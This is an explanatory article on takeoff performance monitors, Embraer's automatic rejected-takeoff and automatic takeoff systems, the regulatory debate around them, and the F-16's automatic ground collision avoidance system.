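T is engine thrust, D is drag, W is weight, L is lift and m is mass. W − L is the load on the wheels, which shrinks as lift increases, and μ is the friction coefficient, which the team set at 0.015 for a dry runway.

The program calculates speed and distance from the expected acceleration. It marks the points on a drawing of the runway where the aircraft should reach V1 and rotation speed, the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. It also draws a limit line at the farthest point where an aircraft that lost an engine at V1 can begin to rotate and still clear a 35-foot barrier at the end of the runway.

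Once the aircraft is rolling, accelerometers measure its acceleration, and the program keeps recalculating the rotation point. If the aircraft accelerates more slowly than predicted, a marker slides along the drawing from the original prediction towards the limit line. The program also calculates where the aircraft would stop under full braking.

A modest shortfall in acceleration uses up a lot of runway. At a steady acceleration, the distance needed to reach a given speed is the speed squared divided by twice the acceleration. An aircraft that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches 140 knots after about 1,300 metres. If its acceleration is 15% lower, at 1.7 m/s², it needs about 1,525 metres, or 18% more.

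The display also advises the crew whether to stop or continue. A red STOP flag appears if an engine fails below V1, if both engines fail, if the predicted rotation point passes the limit line, or if the acceleration differs too much from the expected value. If an engine fails above V1, a green flag recommends continuing. On a long runway, where the crew could still safely do either, the designers at first showed a flashing amber flag. Pilots did not want to make another decision at that moment, and NASA dropped the flag.

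About three seconds after the pilot set the throttles, the program shifted its expected acceleration curve to match the measured acceleration, to correct for a presumed error in its friction estimate. The acceleration check could then no longer detect a shortfall that had been present from the start, such as one caused by an understated weight. The shortfall still moved the rotation marker, but no red flag would appear until the marker crossed the limit line. The team later suggested removing this adjustment, which it thought had little practical benefit and might sometimes do harm.

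The monitor also could not detect a bang or a vibration. Most of the stops after V1 that van Es collected had causes other than the engines. A burst tyre would trigger this monitor only if it slowed the aircraft enough.

### Pilots' opinions and false flags

In NASA's first test of the display, 32 experienced pilots used it in a Boeing 737 simulator and rated it satisfactory to good, according to *Simulator evaluation of a display for a Takeoff Performance Monitoring System*. The team then revised the display and added a simpler version projected onto the pilot's view of the runway. Middleton, Srivatsan and Person (1992), in *Simulator Evaluation of Displays for a Revised Takeoff Performance Monitoring System*, tested both versions on 17 pilots, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The pilots worked in pairs, and each flew about 20 takeoffs and monitored about 20 more. The test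 conditions included engine failures, excess drag and wrong wind data.

The researchers used ratings from 14 of the 17 pilots. Eleven of the 14 rated the projected display excellent or very good, and eleven rated the instrument panel display good or very good. All 17 said they would like at least the panel display in their own cockpits.

These are opinions about a display, and a pilot can find a display clear and useful but still make the same decisions as before. Middleton and colleagues did not report how often the crews stopped or continued correctly, and they did not run the same emergencies without the monitor for comparison.

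The simulator studies also left out noise in the sensor signals, which mattered in the flight test. Between 1987 and 1989, NASA ran the monitor on a Boeing 737 through 55 takeoffs and 30 situations that called for a stop, always on dry runways. Seventeen of the 30 were simulated engine failures, and in ten the pilot slowed the takeoff by raising the spoilers, wing panels that add drag. To spare the brakes and avoid dangerous stops, the crew usually took off as planned after the STOP flag appeared, and they braked hard to a stop only three times.

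The test therefore measured the monitor more than the pilots. The pilot watching the display sat in a research cockpit inside the fuselage and gave advice over an intercom. Even in a planned stop at 80 knots, this pilot's call to stop and the response from the pilot at the controls took about three seconds. At 100 knots, they took slightly less than two.

A laser on the ground tracked two of the normal takeoffs. In both, the aircraft reached rotation speed only about 50 feet beyond the point predicted before the roll. But the position the monitor calculated during the roll was 240 to 270 feet behind the aircraft's actual position, roughly the distance it traveled in a second, which made the remaining runway look longer than it was. Calculating the position from ground speed instead would have reduced the error to about 60 feet.

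The false warnings were more troubling. In one normal takeoff, STOP flashed three times for about a second each, which distracted and worried the crew. The monitor had adjusted its expected acceleration curve just as a noisy acceleration signal dipped, so it set the curve too low. The aircraft's ordinary acceleration then exceeded the upper limit and triggered the STOP warning.

Engineers first tried to fix this by requiring the signal to stay out of range for several samples in a row, at 20 samples a second. That reduced the false flags, but some remained even when they required ten samples. Widening the permitted error from 10% to 15% would probably have been enough by itself, but it would also let larger real shortfalls go unreported.

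### Why nobody bought one

The Dutch laboratory NLR built a similar monitor. Its display used coloured bars to mark where the aircraft could still stop and where it could safely fly. The two stretches normally overlap. If an engine failed in a gap between them, the aircraft could neither stop on the runway nor continue and clear the required height. The monitoring pilot would call "stop gap" on seeing the gap ahead, while there was still room to stop.

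NLR compared pilots' decisions with and without the monitor. Ratan Khatwa, one of its researchers, told Learmount that decisions improved dramatically in the simulator and that nothing else in the pilots' performance got worse. The monitor helped most when an engine failed on an aircraft already accelerating somewhat too slowly, and when the shortfall in acceleration was large enough for the monitor to confirm at low speed. This is better evidence than NASA's ratings, but Learmount's reports give no error rates, and Khatwa was judging his own laboratory's product. The pilots had also studied a manual and practised for half a day, and they knew that faults were coming.

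Bove and Andersen (2002), in *The effect of an advisory system on pilots' go/no-go decision*, tested another prototype in a full-flight simulator, which they had designed to help pilots judge acceleration and deceleration during the takeoff roll. They concluded that the prototype had "a promising potential to improve take-off safety", a much more cautious conclusion than Khatwa's.

NASA and NLR both shelved their programmes and said it was up to regulators and industry to continue. At the time, Learmount found no aviation authority with a policy on takeoff monitors, no manufacturer planning to make one and no airline wanting to buy one. He put the decisions down almost entirely to fear of false warnings. Khatwa thought many organisations were also tired of the subject because it had been around for so long.

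The fear was reasonable, because serious shortfalls are rare and false warnings could easily outnumber real ones. A false STOP at 130 knots could send a sound aircraft off the end of the runway. NASA's monitor had produced false flags during 85 test runs, though while using a poor sensor signal that engineers soon replaced.

### Warning while stopping is still easy

NLR had suggested silencing the monitor above about 100 knots but had no plans to test the idea. IFALPA asked for something similar in 2018. It wanted every commercial transport aircraft to have a simple acceleration check that would call out "stop" if the discrepancy was large. The call should come early enough for the aircraft to stop on any runway, however slippery. IFALPA's position was that more elaborate monitors could wait for further research.

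By then Airbus was already fitting such a check, on top of a series of checks that begin before the aircraft moves. Airbus' *Takeoff Surveillance & Monitoring Functions* describes the sequence:

| Stage | What the aircraft's computers check |
|---|---|
| Cockpit preparation | Whether the weight and takeoff speeds are plausible, and whether the runway is long enough to lift off |
| Engine start | The liftoff distance again, using the measured fuel quantity |
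| Taxiing | Whether the flaps and trim match the data the crew entered, then the speeds and liftoff distance again |
| Takeoff thrust applied | Whether the aircraft is on the intended runway, with enough of it ahead |
| 30 to 90 knots | Whether the aircraft is accelerating as expected |

If the acceleration is more than 15% off the expected value when the aircraft reaches 90 knots, a red warning appears, and Airbus recommends rejecting the takeoff. Airbus offers the earlier checks on all the models it currently makes, but lists the acceleration check only for the A380 and A350.

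A warning at 90 knots is well timed because an aircraft braking at 3 m/s² needs only about 360 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 864 metres from 140 knots. The sluggish aircraft, which accelerates at 1.7 m/s², reaches 90 knots after about 630 metres. Even if the pilot takes three seconds to begin braking, the aircraft stops about 1,220 metres from its starting point. If it had kept accelerating, it would have reached 140 knots at 1,525 metres.

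The pilot does not have to diagnose the fault either, because at 90 knots stopping is safe whether the cause is a wrong weight or a dragging brake. Under the threshold rule, weaker evidence justifies stopping at this speed because a needless stop does much less harm. Tom Landers of Gulfstream, who chairs a US committee on takeoff monitors, said that in certification terms a mistaken call to stop might count as minor at 40 knots, major at 90 and catastrophic above V1.

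A check at 90 knots catches only gross errors. If only the weight is wrong, the aircraft has to be roughly a sixth heavier than the crew entered before its acceleration falls 15% short. The check also cannot help with anything that goes wrong later. It would probably have given no warning at Vancouver, Louisville and Ypsilanti, where the crews had no sign of trouble until after V1.

The checks made before the takeoff roll may matter more than those made during it. In April 2025, Airbus told the committees working on a standard that perhaps 90% of the alerts in service came before the aircraft began to accelerate. The crew can resolve an alert at the gate with a few minutes of retyping. But these checks also give false alarms when the runway database is out of date, and on many of the aircraft the crew can switch the checks off.

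### Should a monitor allow for an engine failure?

A first attempt to write a European standard for these monitors ended in 2015. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, reports in *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) that the group working on it concluded a standard was not yet possible, partly because the technology was immature. Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States, tried again in 2024 with joint committees, WG-129 and SC-244. At the committees' first meeting, the UK's accident investigators reported 42 relevant events since 2018.

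By then several manufacturers had working systems. EUROCAE and RTCA's *Kick-off Meeting Minutes of Meeting* (2024) record that Boeing's system checked the remaining runway when the pilot set takeoff thrust, then checked the acceleration at 70 knots. Honeywell and Collins had warnings for low acceleration, and Embraer held patents, including one for automatically rejecting a takeoff.

EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) would require takeoff monitors on new designs of large aircraft. The monitors would have to check the crew's data and the aircraft's position. On most designs with a maximum takeoff mass of 35,000 kg or more, they would also have to monitor the aircraft's performance during the takeoff roll. The warning would have to come far enough below V1 for a safe stop, and the crew would keep the final decision.

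The main dispute is over what the monitor should predict. One test is whether the aircraft, with all its engines working, will lift off before the runway ends. A stricter test is whether it would still be safe if an engine failed at V1. An aircraft that accelerates slowly can pass the first test and fail the second, because it has used up runway it would need after an engine failure. Airbus's checks compare only the liftoff distance with the runway available.

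EUROCAE and RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy Meeting Minutes* (2025) records arguments from that April about whether a monitor should allow for an engine failure. A twin-engined aircraft that loses an engine loses more than half its acceleration, because drag and friction remain. Boeing argued that a monitor cannot project the distance from measured acceleration if it must assume a failure that has not happened. Embraer added that engines can fail partly as well as completely. EASA accepted that predicting the effect of a failure during the roll might be too difficult. It proposed that the checks before takeoff should allow for an engine failure, while the check during the roll could, at minimum, consider only the runway available.

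The published draft only partly settles the matter. It lets manufacturers simply compare measured acceleration with expected acceleration, but a note adds that any reference distance should account for an engine failure at V1. NASA's limit line and NLR's coloured bars both accounted for such a failure decades ago. But drawing a line on a research display is much easier than guaranteeing that a monitor will not give false warnings on thousands of airliners. Airbus doubted that current technology could meet EASA's demands. Its onboard calculations differ from those in the certified flight manual, and it warned that holding the monitor to the manual's figures could cause nuisance alerts.

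EASA told the committees in April 2025 that it might publish the rule by the end of that year. Its consultation on the draft ran until October 3, 2025. After considering the comments, EASA can change its specifications for new designs itself, but only the European Commission can extend the requirement to existing designs still in production. EASA said it would not require airlines to add monitors to models that are out of production.

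### When pilots trust the advice too much

At the April meeting, a participant from Embraer asked whether a pilot who must reject the takeoff at every alert is still making a decision. The representative of the pilots' union ALPA replied that the correct word was "should" rather than "must". Experiments on over-reliance on automation suggest that the wording may make little difference to what pilots do.

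In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues showed about two dozen airline pilots a false engine-fire message during simulated flights. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although its other instruments looked normal. The probability matching that Clark and Bustamante described leads people to do the opposite and ignore most alarms from an unreliable system. The two findings are compatible because pilots who have seldom known a warning to be false have little reason to doubt the next one. Making false alarms rarer may therefore make the remaining ones more dangerous.

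An experiment at Delft University of Technology compared several displays for helicopter pilots. The pilots solved 6 of 16 abnormal situations optimally with an advisory display and 14 of 16 with the others. The sample is small, and if each pilot flew several of the situations, one person's habits would count more than once. But the gap is too wide to dismiss as luck. Advice that is good in the situations its designers foresaw can leave a pilot worse off in others.

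NASA's team hoped to avoid over-reliance by showing the evidence alongside the advice. They meant the flag to prompt the pilot to glance at the markers and engine readings before deciding. There may be time for that at 60 knots, but there is hardly any near V1, where a pilot would have to either trust the flag or ignore it. Over-reliance is less dangerous when the warning comes early, because a pilot who obeys a false alarm at 90 knots normally only loses some time and heats the brakes.

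Pilots can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. EASA's draft would allow the system to fail without any indication as often as once in 1,000 flight hours. It classes such a failure as minor because the aircraft flies as it did before. That reasoning assumes that crews go on checking their figures as carefully as they did without a monitor.

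## Automatic takeoff and automatic rejection of a takeoff

Takeoff monitors leave it to the pilot to stop the aircraft. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, has designed two systems that act by themselves during takeoff. One, which Embraer has patented, would brake the aircraft to a stop after an engine failure. The other, which Brazil certified in November 2026, raises the nose and flies the start of the climb. The same engineers worked on both systems, which are easy to confuse, but only the patented one would decide whether to stop.

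### Stopping above V1

*Short Rejected Takeoff System and Method* (Reis, Guedes and colleagues, 2020) lists two allowances in addition to the one second that certification gives the pilot to recognise an engine failure. The first is one second for each later action, and the second is the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1, which is 144 metres at 140 knots. On a short runway, the allowances limit how much the aircraft can carry. Existing automatic brakes don't help with this, because they engage only after the pilot pulls back the thrust levers.

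In the patented design, the engine's control computer signals a failure to the flight control computer before a pilot could feel the aircraft swing towards the dead engine. The flight control computer then compares the aircraft's speed with a limit called VSHORT, which it calculated before takeoff from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. If the speed is below VSHORT, it applies the brakes, raises the spoilers and commands reverse thrust without pilot input; if the speed is above VSHORT, it lets the takeoff continue. The crew gets an alert in both cases.

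Only an engine failure or an engine fire can trigger the stop. An earlier patent allowed automatic stops only below V1, a restriction the Embraer inventors thought unsuitable for some uses. They set VSHORT above V1 because a computer reacts almost instantly.

A quicker stop after an engine failure does not by itself permit a heavier takeoff, because certification uses the longer of two stopping distances, one with a failed engine and one with all engines running. The all-engine distance is usually longer because two idling engines produce more forward thrust than one. Pilots would still handle stops for faults that leave both engines running, and would still need time to react. Reis and colleagues therefore give pilots a separate, lower V1. They set it so that, at the heavier weight, a pilot stopping from V1 with both engines running uses the same length of runway as the computer stopping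 from VSHORT with one engine failed.

The aircraft from the earlier examples can show roughly what this is worth. It accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 3 m/s² and has a V1 of 140 knots. It needs 1,296 m to reach V1, 144 m for the two-second allowance and 864 m to brake, which makes 2,304 m. Suppose the runway is exactly that long and the computer reacts instantly, so that the 144 m become available for extra weight. Let k be the new weight divided by the old. A heavier aircraft gains speed more slowly and also needs more speed to fly, so the acceleration distance grows with k² and the braking distance with k:

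1,296k² + 864k = 2,304

This gives a k of about 1.04, or 4% more weight. For an airline, 4% of an aircraft's total weight is a lot of passengers or fuel.

| | Ordinary aircraft | With automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight | 100% | 104% |
| Pilots' V1 | 140 knots | 138 knots |
| VSHORT | none | 143 knots |
| Runway needed | 2,304 m | 2,304 m |

The calculation leaves out the difference between one and two idling engines, and the patent gives no figures of its own for the gain in weight.

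The design would probably handle engine failures better than many pilots. Some pilots take four seconds or more to act on a call to stop, so a two-second allowance is too short for them. The computer could also reject a takeoff at speeds where a pilot should continue, because it could still stop the aircraft on the runway.

That also makes a false alarm less harmful. If the computer stops a sound aircraft at 142 knots, the aircraft should stay on the runway, whereas a pilot who made the same mistake would probably run off the end. Under the threshold rule, a less harmful false alarm justifies acting on weaker evidence. But the aircraft will stop in time only if the brakes and the runway surface are as good as the calculation assumed, since the extra payload has used up the reserve. Reis and colleagues require a "highly reliable determination" that an engine has failed. They suggest that temperature,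 thrust, vibration or noise sensors could supply it, but give no error rates and report no tests. They also describe no way for a pilot to override the stop.

### If the system misses an engine failure

The patent contains no procedure for an engine failure that the system does not detect, so the outcome in that case has to be inferred from the design.

Ordinarily, V1 guarantees the crew at least one safe option. The patented system is supposed to stop the aircraft automatically if an engine fails between 138 and 143 knots, so the heavier weight only has to allow for a continued takeoff from 143 knots. If the system does not act in that range, the pilots are going too fast to be sure of stopping and too slowly to be sure of clearing the obstacles ahead. NLR's takeoff monitor would have warned of the same kind of gap.

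If one engine fails at 140 knots, and the aircraft keeps accelerating at 0.8 m/s² on the other, a pilot who begins to brake two seconds later will leave the end of the runway at about 46 knots. A pilot who continues the takeoff will need about 80 metres more than calculated to reach 143 knots, and will cross the end of the runway lower than planned. Continuing looks like the smaller risk, and it is also what the pilots would do if they followed their own V1 of 138 knots. The worst response would be to wait for the computer to brake and then, when it doesn't, brake by hand.

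However, the gap lasts only about 1.2 seconds of a 37-second takeoff roll, the time an aircraft accelerating normally takes to go from 138 to 143 knots. If an engine fails once in 100,000 takeoffs, at a random moment in the roll, and the system misses 1% of failures, a missed failure falls inside the gap about once in 300 million takeoffs. Those inputs are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for the gap to become the main objection to the design.

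### Faults the system does not recognise

Problems unrelated to the engines are a more serious concern. They accounted for about four in five of the post-V1 stops that van Es collected for 1994 to 2008. The patented system would do nothing about a burst tyre or a jammed elevator, but it would still affect how such an event ends, because the aircraft would be heavier. This too is an inference, from simple arithmetic.

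If a crew finds at 150 knots that the aircraft will not fly and brakes at once, the ordinary aircraft in the example leaves the runway at about 63 knots. The heavier aircraft, which has used more runway to reach 150 knots, leaves it at about 74 knots, with about 40% more energy still to lose. Stops that pilots begin by V1 would still fit on the runway, because the design lowers V1 to ensure this. The harm would fall on crews who have good reason to stop after V1, like the captain at Ypsilanti. The design would therefore transfer risk from engine failures to other late faults.

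The system would also detect only part of some faults. In the Los Angeles accident of 1997, investigators found what looked like a piece of tyre tread in an engine. The patented system would detect only the engine failure and would reject the takeoff at speeds up to 143 knots, even though the aircraft had lost part of its braking along with the tyre. A pilot would have felt the vibration first and might or might not have suspected the tyre.

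Pilots would also have to interpret the absence of automatic braking. If they heard a bang at 139 knots and the system did not brake, the engines could be fine or the system could have missed a failure. The crew would have to identify the fault to know which, and crews already find that difficult.

This danger arises only if the airline uses the saved stopping distance to take off at a higher weight. At the old weight, or on a runway with room to spare, the same system would shorten stops after engine failures without making any other case worse.

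Embraer itself seems to have preferred a takeoff monitor to automatic rejection. At the first meeting of the takeoff monitoring committees in April 2024, its representatives described two patented ideas, automatic rejection and a monitor that would check acceleration continuously from 20 knots to V1. According to the EUROCAE and RTCA minutes, Embraer had given priority to the monitor because it considered that idea more useful. The minutes do not include its reasons for this view, but a monitor would also catch some faults unrelated to the engines.

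### The system that Brazil certified

Embraer's automatic takeoff system is called the Embraer Auto Takeoff System (EATS), formerly the Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System (E2TS). Embraer applied in 2021 to add it to the E195-E2, a twin-engined airliner with up to 146 seats (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The company planned to have the system ready in the last quarter of 2025 but later moved the date to 2027 (Ostrower, *Embraer slides readiness of E2 automatic take off system to 2027*). On November 30, 2026, Embraer announced that Anac, Brazil's civil aviation agency, had certified the system. Embraer describes this as the first certification of such a system on a commercial aircraft.

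Embraer's automatic takeoff system takes control of pitch and bank once the pilots advance the thrust levers, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. The pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway. Luís Carlos Affonso, Embraer's head of engineering, who has flown the aircraft with the system, described the sequence to FlightGlobal. The crew arms the system after lining up, then engages the autopilot and the autothrottle. They make the usual speed calls, but nobody pulls back on the controls after "rotate". If a pilot does pull back, the system disengages.

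Affonso said that operating procedures are otherwise "absolutely the same". Neither he nor the FAA describes the system as closing the throttles or braking. The crew therefore still decides whether to stop, under the same V1 rule.

The crew may have different evidence for that decision, though. At Ypsilanti the captain discovered the jammed elevator by pulling on the column and getting no response. With automatic rotation, the pilots would see only that the nose was not rising. They might recognize the problem just as quickly, or they might first wonder whether the system had failed, take over and try the controls themselves, which would use more runway. A computer that commands the elevator could compare the command with the aircraft's response much faster than a person can, but whether the crew benefits depends on how soon the system alerts them.

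### Why rotation affects runway length

The certified takeoff distance runs from brake release until the aircraft reaches 35 feet, and it assumes that the pilot raises the nose at a certain rate. Airbus procedures specify 3 degrees per second, but the company describes a takeoff in which the pilot averaged only 1 degree per second. The aircraft had accelerated normally, but raising the nose so slowly greatly lengthened the takeoff. If an aircraft had to pitch up by 9 degrees, the slower rate would add six seconds, in which it would travel more than 400 metres at 140 knots. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the aircraft keeps gaining speed and can leave the ground at a smaller angle.

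Pilots cannot easily correct such a habit because most cockpits do not display the rotation rate. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) describes an extreme case in which an aircraft could not reach the required rate however the crew moved the controls. Crews had come to think its slow rotation was normal. Automatic rotation would not have fixed that aircraft, but a computer that recorded the rate on every takeoff might have revealed the problem.

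Rotating too sharply is also dangerous, because the tail can strike the runway. Pilots avoid this by raising the nose slightly less than the aircraft's geometry allows. Embraer's system first pitches up as far as it can without a tail strike, then increases the pitch as soon as the wheels leave the ground. One of Embraer's patents, *Climb-optimized auto takeoff system*, states the general rule that the aircraft follows whichever limit is tightest at each moment, whereas a simpler method would hold one cautious pitch angle throughout.

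Another patent application, *Enhanced Take-Off System* (Carneiro, De Tarso Ferreira and colleagues, 2020), describes a system that also lowers the takeoff speeds and deliberately sets the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, out of trim. A patent is poor evidence of what a company finally builds, so the certified version may do neither.

### Safety margin or payload

Affonso told CNN that the gain comes from smaller margins, since a pilot needs some room for error but with a system this consistent "you don't need the same margins". Some of the shorter distance also comes from the steeper climb, which would help even if every pilot rotated perfectly.

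The safety gain depends on how the airline uses the saved distance. Suppose a runway provides 1,650 m of takeoff distance and takeoffs by pilots average 1,500 m, with a standard deviation of 50 m. The system reduces the standard deviation to 10 m. The airline can keep the aircraft's weight the same or add load until the average takeoff needs 1,620 m. The last column assumes that the system disengages just before rotation and the pilot rotates by hand.

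| | Average | Standard deviation | Spare distance on average | Chance of needing over 1,650 m by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rotates | 1,500 m | 50 m | 150 m | 0.1% |
| System rotates, same weight | 1,500 m | 10 m | 150 m | 0.1% |
| System rotates, heavier aircraft | 1,620 m | 10 m | 30 m | 27% |

As long as the system works, the heavier aircraft is as unlikely to exceed 1,650 m as it was at the old weight with a pilot rotating, since both averages are three standard deviations below the limit. But the old reserve of 150 m also covered errors unrelated to rotation, such as a wrong weight or a change in the wind, and the heavier aircraft has only 30 m to cover them.

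An aircraft that exceeds the figure does not necessarily crash. It may be at 25 feet where the calculation put it at 35, and with both engines running it would soon make up the difference. The dangerous case is a disengagement combined with an engine failure on a short runway, which should be very rare.

The calculated figures can also be wrong. In April 2023 Anac ordered a correction for the E2 family because the performance software could calculate too low a height for levelling off after takeoff. The FAA notice on the problem warns that an aircraft that lost an engine might fail to clear obstacles at some airports. Flying more precisely would not correct this error, because the aircraft would still level off too low.

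Pilots on an anonymous forum have argued over the same question. In *Embraer Enhanced Take Off System (E²TS)*, one asked how a crew would know that a takeoff with minimal margins was going wrong, and whether they could then fly accurately enough to clear the obstacles after losing an engine. Another replied that the system could improve performance without changing the margins that certification requires, and that on most takeoffs it would give extra height. Both probably have a point. Most runways are longer than the aircraft needs, and there the extra height makes the takeoff safer. On short runways, airlines will want to use the improved performance to carry more weight.

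Embraer markets the system for those runways. In its announcement, reproduced in Orient Aviation's *Embraer Auto Takeoff System first to receive regulatory approval* (2026), Embraer names London City, Key West and Santos Dumont in Rio de Janeiro, and promises that airlines can "maximize payload". Avelo Airlines, which ordered 50 of the aircraft in September 2025 with options on 50 more, gave the system's use at short runways as one reason for its order. Little of the gain at those airports is likely to remain as safety margin.

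### The proposed US conditions and the pilots' objections

On October 27, 2026, the FAA proposed special conditions for the system, because its existing rules assume that a person performs the rotation. Those rules test how much the takeoff suffers if a pilot's technique varies. The proposal substitutes the errors a machine can make, such as a sensor that reads slightly wrong and so starts the rotation too early or too late. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, gives the main requirements:

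- After an engine failure, the takeoff distance must stay within the figure published in the flight manual, even with the expected variations in the system.
- With both engines running, the system must not lengthen the applicable takeoff distance by more than 1%.
- Embraer must show that the system does not make the aircraft unsafe to fly, including when it is out of trim.

The 1% limit on the system's own variation is strict, at about 16 m on a takeoff distance of 1,650 m. It would stop Embraer from publishing distances that the system can achieve only when it performs at its best. It does not determine what should happen when the system stops working and a pilot has to rotate instead.

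ALPA, the pilots' union, filed its objections on November 27, and *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes them. Captain Christopher Sidor wrote that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" when the aircraft may need rapid, skilled intervention. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to a part of the flight that lasts a few seconds. ALPA wants the FAA to require an immediate override, with visible and audible alerts for malfunctions. It also asked how the system would respond to wind shear and engine failures.

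Embraer has answers to some of these concerns. Pilots can already disengage the system by pulling on the controls, although ALPA wants the rules to guarantee that override. Patrice London Guedes, who leads the system's technical development and co-invented the automatic stop, told FlightGlobal that the system is "fail passive", meaning that after a single failure it disengages without a significant deviation and returns control to the pilot. It uses three flight-control computers and four air-data sensors. Affonso said that it can handle crosswinds and an engine failure and still rotate more precisely than a typical pilot. AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reported in August that Anac's staff had watched crosswind tests.

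A "fail passive" design is less reassuring on takeoff than on landing. Affonso compares the system to automatic landing, which airliners have used for about 50 years. But as a member of the pilots' forum pointed out, a pilot can usually climb away and try again if an automatic landing fails. If an automatic takeoff fails at rotation speed, the aircraft is past V1 and the pilot has to fly it off the runway immediately, perhaps after months without rotating by hand. Embraer plans half a day of classroom training, which may be enough to explain how the system behaves but will not keep pilots in practice at rotating by hand.

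Affonso also called failures "extremely improbable", which in aircraft certification normally means about one per billion flight hours. He may have used the phrase loosely or meant only dangerous failures, since a system that disengages after a single fault will disengage as often as such faults occur.

ALPA's most consequential request may be that Embraer demonstrate the required takeoff performance under both automatic and manual control. If that means at the same weight and on the same runway, it would rule out the heavier aircraft in the table, and the airline could keep only the part of the gain that a pilot could reproduce by hand. Passengers would keep the old reserve, but Embraer would lose much of what it is selling. If Embraer may publish separate figures for each mode, the request would have little effect on the company and would not solve the disengagement problem. Boeing has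 also asked the FAA to clarify the conditions, according to Targeted News Service.

Sidor also wrote that "no supporting data has been provided" for the claim that the system improves safety, and that Embraer and the FAA should first demonstrate that a problem exists. The second demand goes too far, because slow rotations do happen and a manufacturer may reasonably offer a system that is equally safe and more profitable. But ALPA has a point about the data. Embraer's published figures are about range. *Embraer Details E-Jet Auto Take-Off System* reports a gain of 250 to 500 nautical miles, and 350 from London City. Embraer refined the system in thousands of simulated takeoffs, but neither its certification announcement nor its interview with FlightGlobal gives the spread of rotation rates with and without the system, measurements of pilot workload, the rate of disengagements, or results from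 takeoffs with an engine failure.

Anac presumably saw such data before it certified the system. Embraer could publish a comparison of automatic and manual rotations without revealing much, and this would be a better response to the union than descriptive language. Both parties have an interest in the matter, since Embraer wants to sell aircraft and ALPA represents the pilots whose work the system takes over.

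### Rules for systems that learn from data

The FAA's approach works because engineers wrote the takeoff system's control law, the formulas that turn measurements of speed and pitch into commands to the elevator. If an airspeed sensor reads two knots high, they can calculate how much too early the aircraft will rotate and how many metres that adds to the takeoff distance. A regulator can then set a limit, such as 1%, and check the calculation against test flights.

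In machine learning, engineers train a program, often a neural network, on examples, and the training sets its internal values. Nobody writes down the rule the program ends up following. Testing it at a hundred points gives less evidence of how it will behave between them than it would for conventional software, and an unusual input can produce an unexpected response. A regulator also has to ask whether the training examples covered the conditions the aircraft will meet.

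In December 2025, eleven months before it certified the automatic takeoff system, Anac announced a special condition for aircraft systems that covers neural networks and machine learning (Anac, 2025). It issued the condition when it approved an onboard system for an Embraer aircraft.

The distinction could matter for the automatic stop. Comparing the aircraft's speed with VSHORT takes one line of code, which anyone can inspect. Recognising a failed engine from noise and vibration is much harder to write as a rule, and engineers now often use machine learning for such tasks. A trained detector might tell an engine stall from a burst tyre better than the pilots did at Vancouver. But engine failures during takeoff are rare, so designers would have few real examples to train it on and would have to rely heavily on simulated ones.

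## Automatic recovery and landing when the pilot may be unable to act

Embraer's automatic takeoff system returns control to the pilots when it fails, which works only if they can fly the aircraft. Two other systems are for pilots who may be unable to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an F-16 fighter up just before it would hit the ground, for example when the pilot has fainted in a dive. Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, picks an airport and lands a small aircraft there if its only pilot has collapsed.

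Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some pilots faint when hard turns drain blood from the brain. Others lose track of which way is up in cloud or at night, or concentrate on a target for too long.

The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, which often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched the system off.

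### How the F-16 system works

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the system takes the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation and continually repeats a short series of steps, which Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out:

1. It scans the stored terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side-on profile of the ground.
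2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, allowing for its weight, configuration and available thrust.
3. It compares that path with the terrain profile.
4. If the path is about to touch the profile, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so that the pilot feels five times normal weight.
5. It returns control to the pilot.

The comparison uses the recovery path, so an F-16 can dive steeply at a hillside without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill. Just before the system takes over, arrows converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. A conscious pilot can override the recovery or add to it. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and, according to Air Force Magazine, levelled off about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

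A simplified calculation shows why the system does not simply act at a fixed height. If the pull-up follows part of a circle, the height it uses is roughly

h = v² (1 − cos θ) / 4g

where v is the speed, θ is the dive angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The divisor is 4g because about one of the five g only supports the aircraft's weight. At 250 m/s, or about 490 knots, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height needed to pull up | Height lost per second of delay |
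|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 43 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m |

A system that acted at 800 metres would work for the steepest dive but interrupt much ordinary low flying, while one that acted at 200 metres would be far too late for that dive. The figures do not include the time the aircraft takes to roll level, which can matter a lot if it is upside down.

### Acting only at the last moment

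The designers measured how late a recovery began by "available reaction time", the time left before a recovery would no longer work. To find out how much time competent pilots leave themselves, Burns's team had them fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to let the available reaction time fall below about 1.5 seconds. The team set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained, when a computer could still recover the aircraft but an unaided pilot could not.

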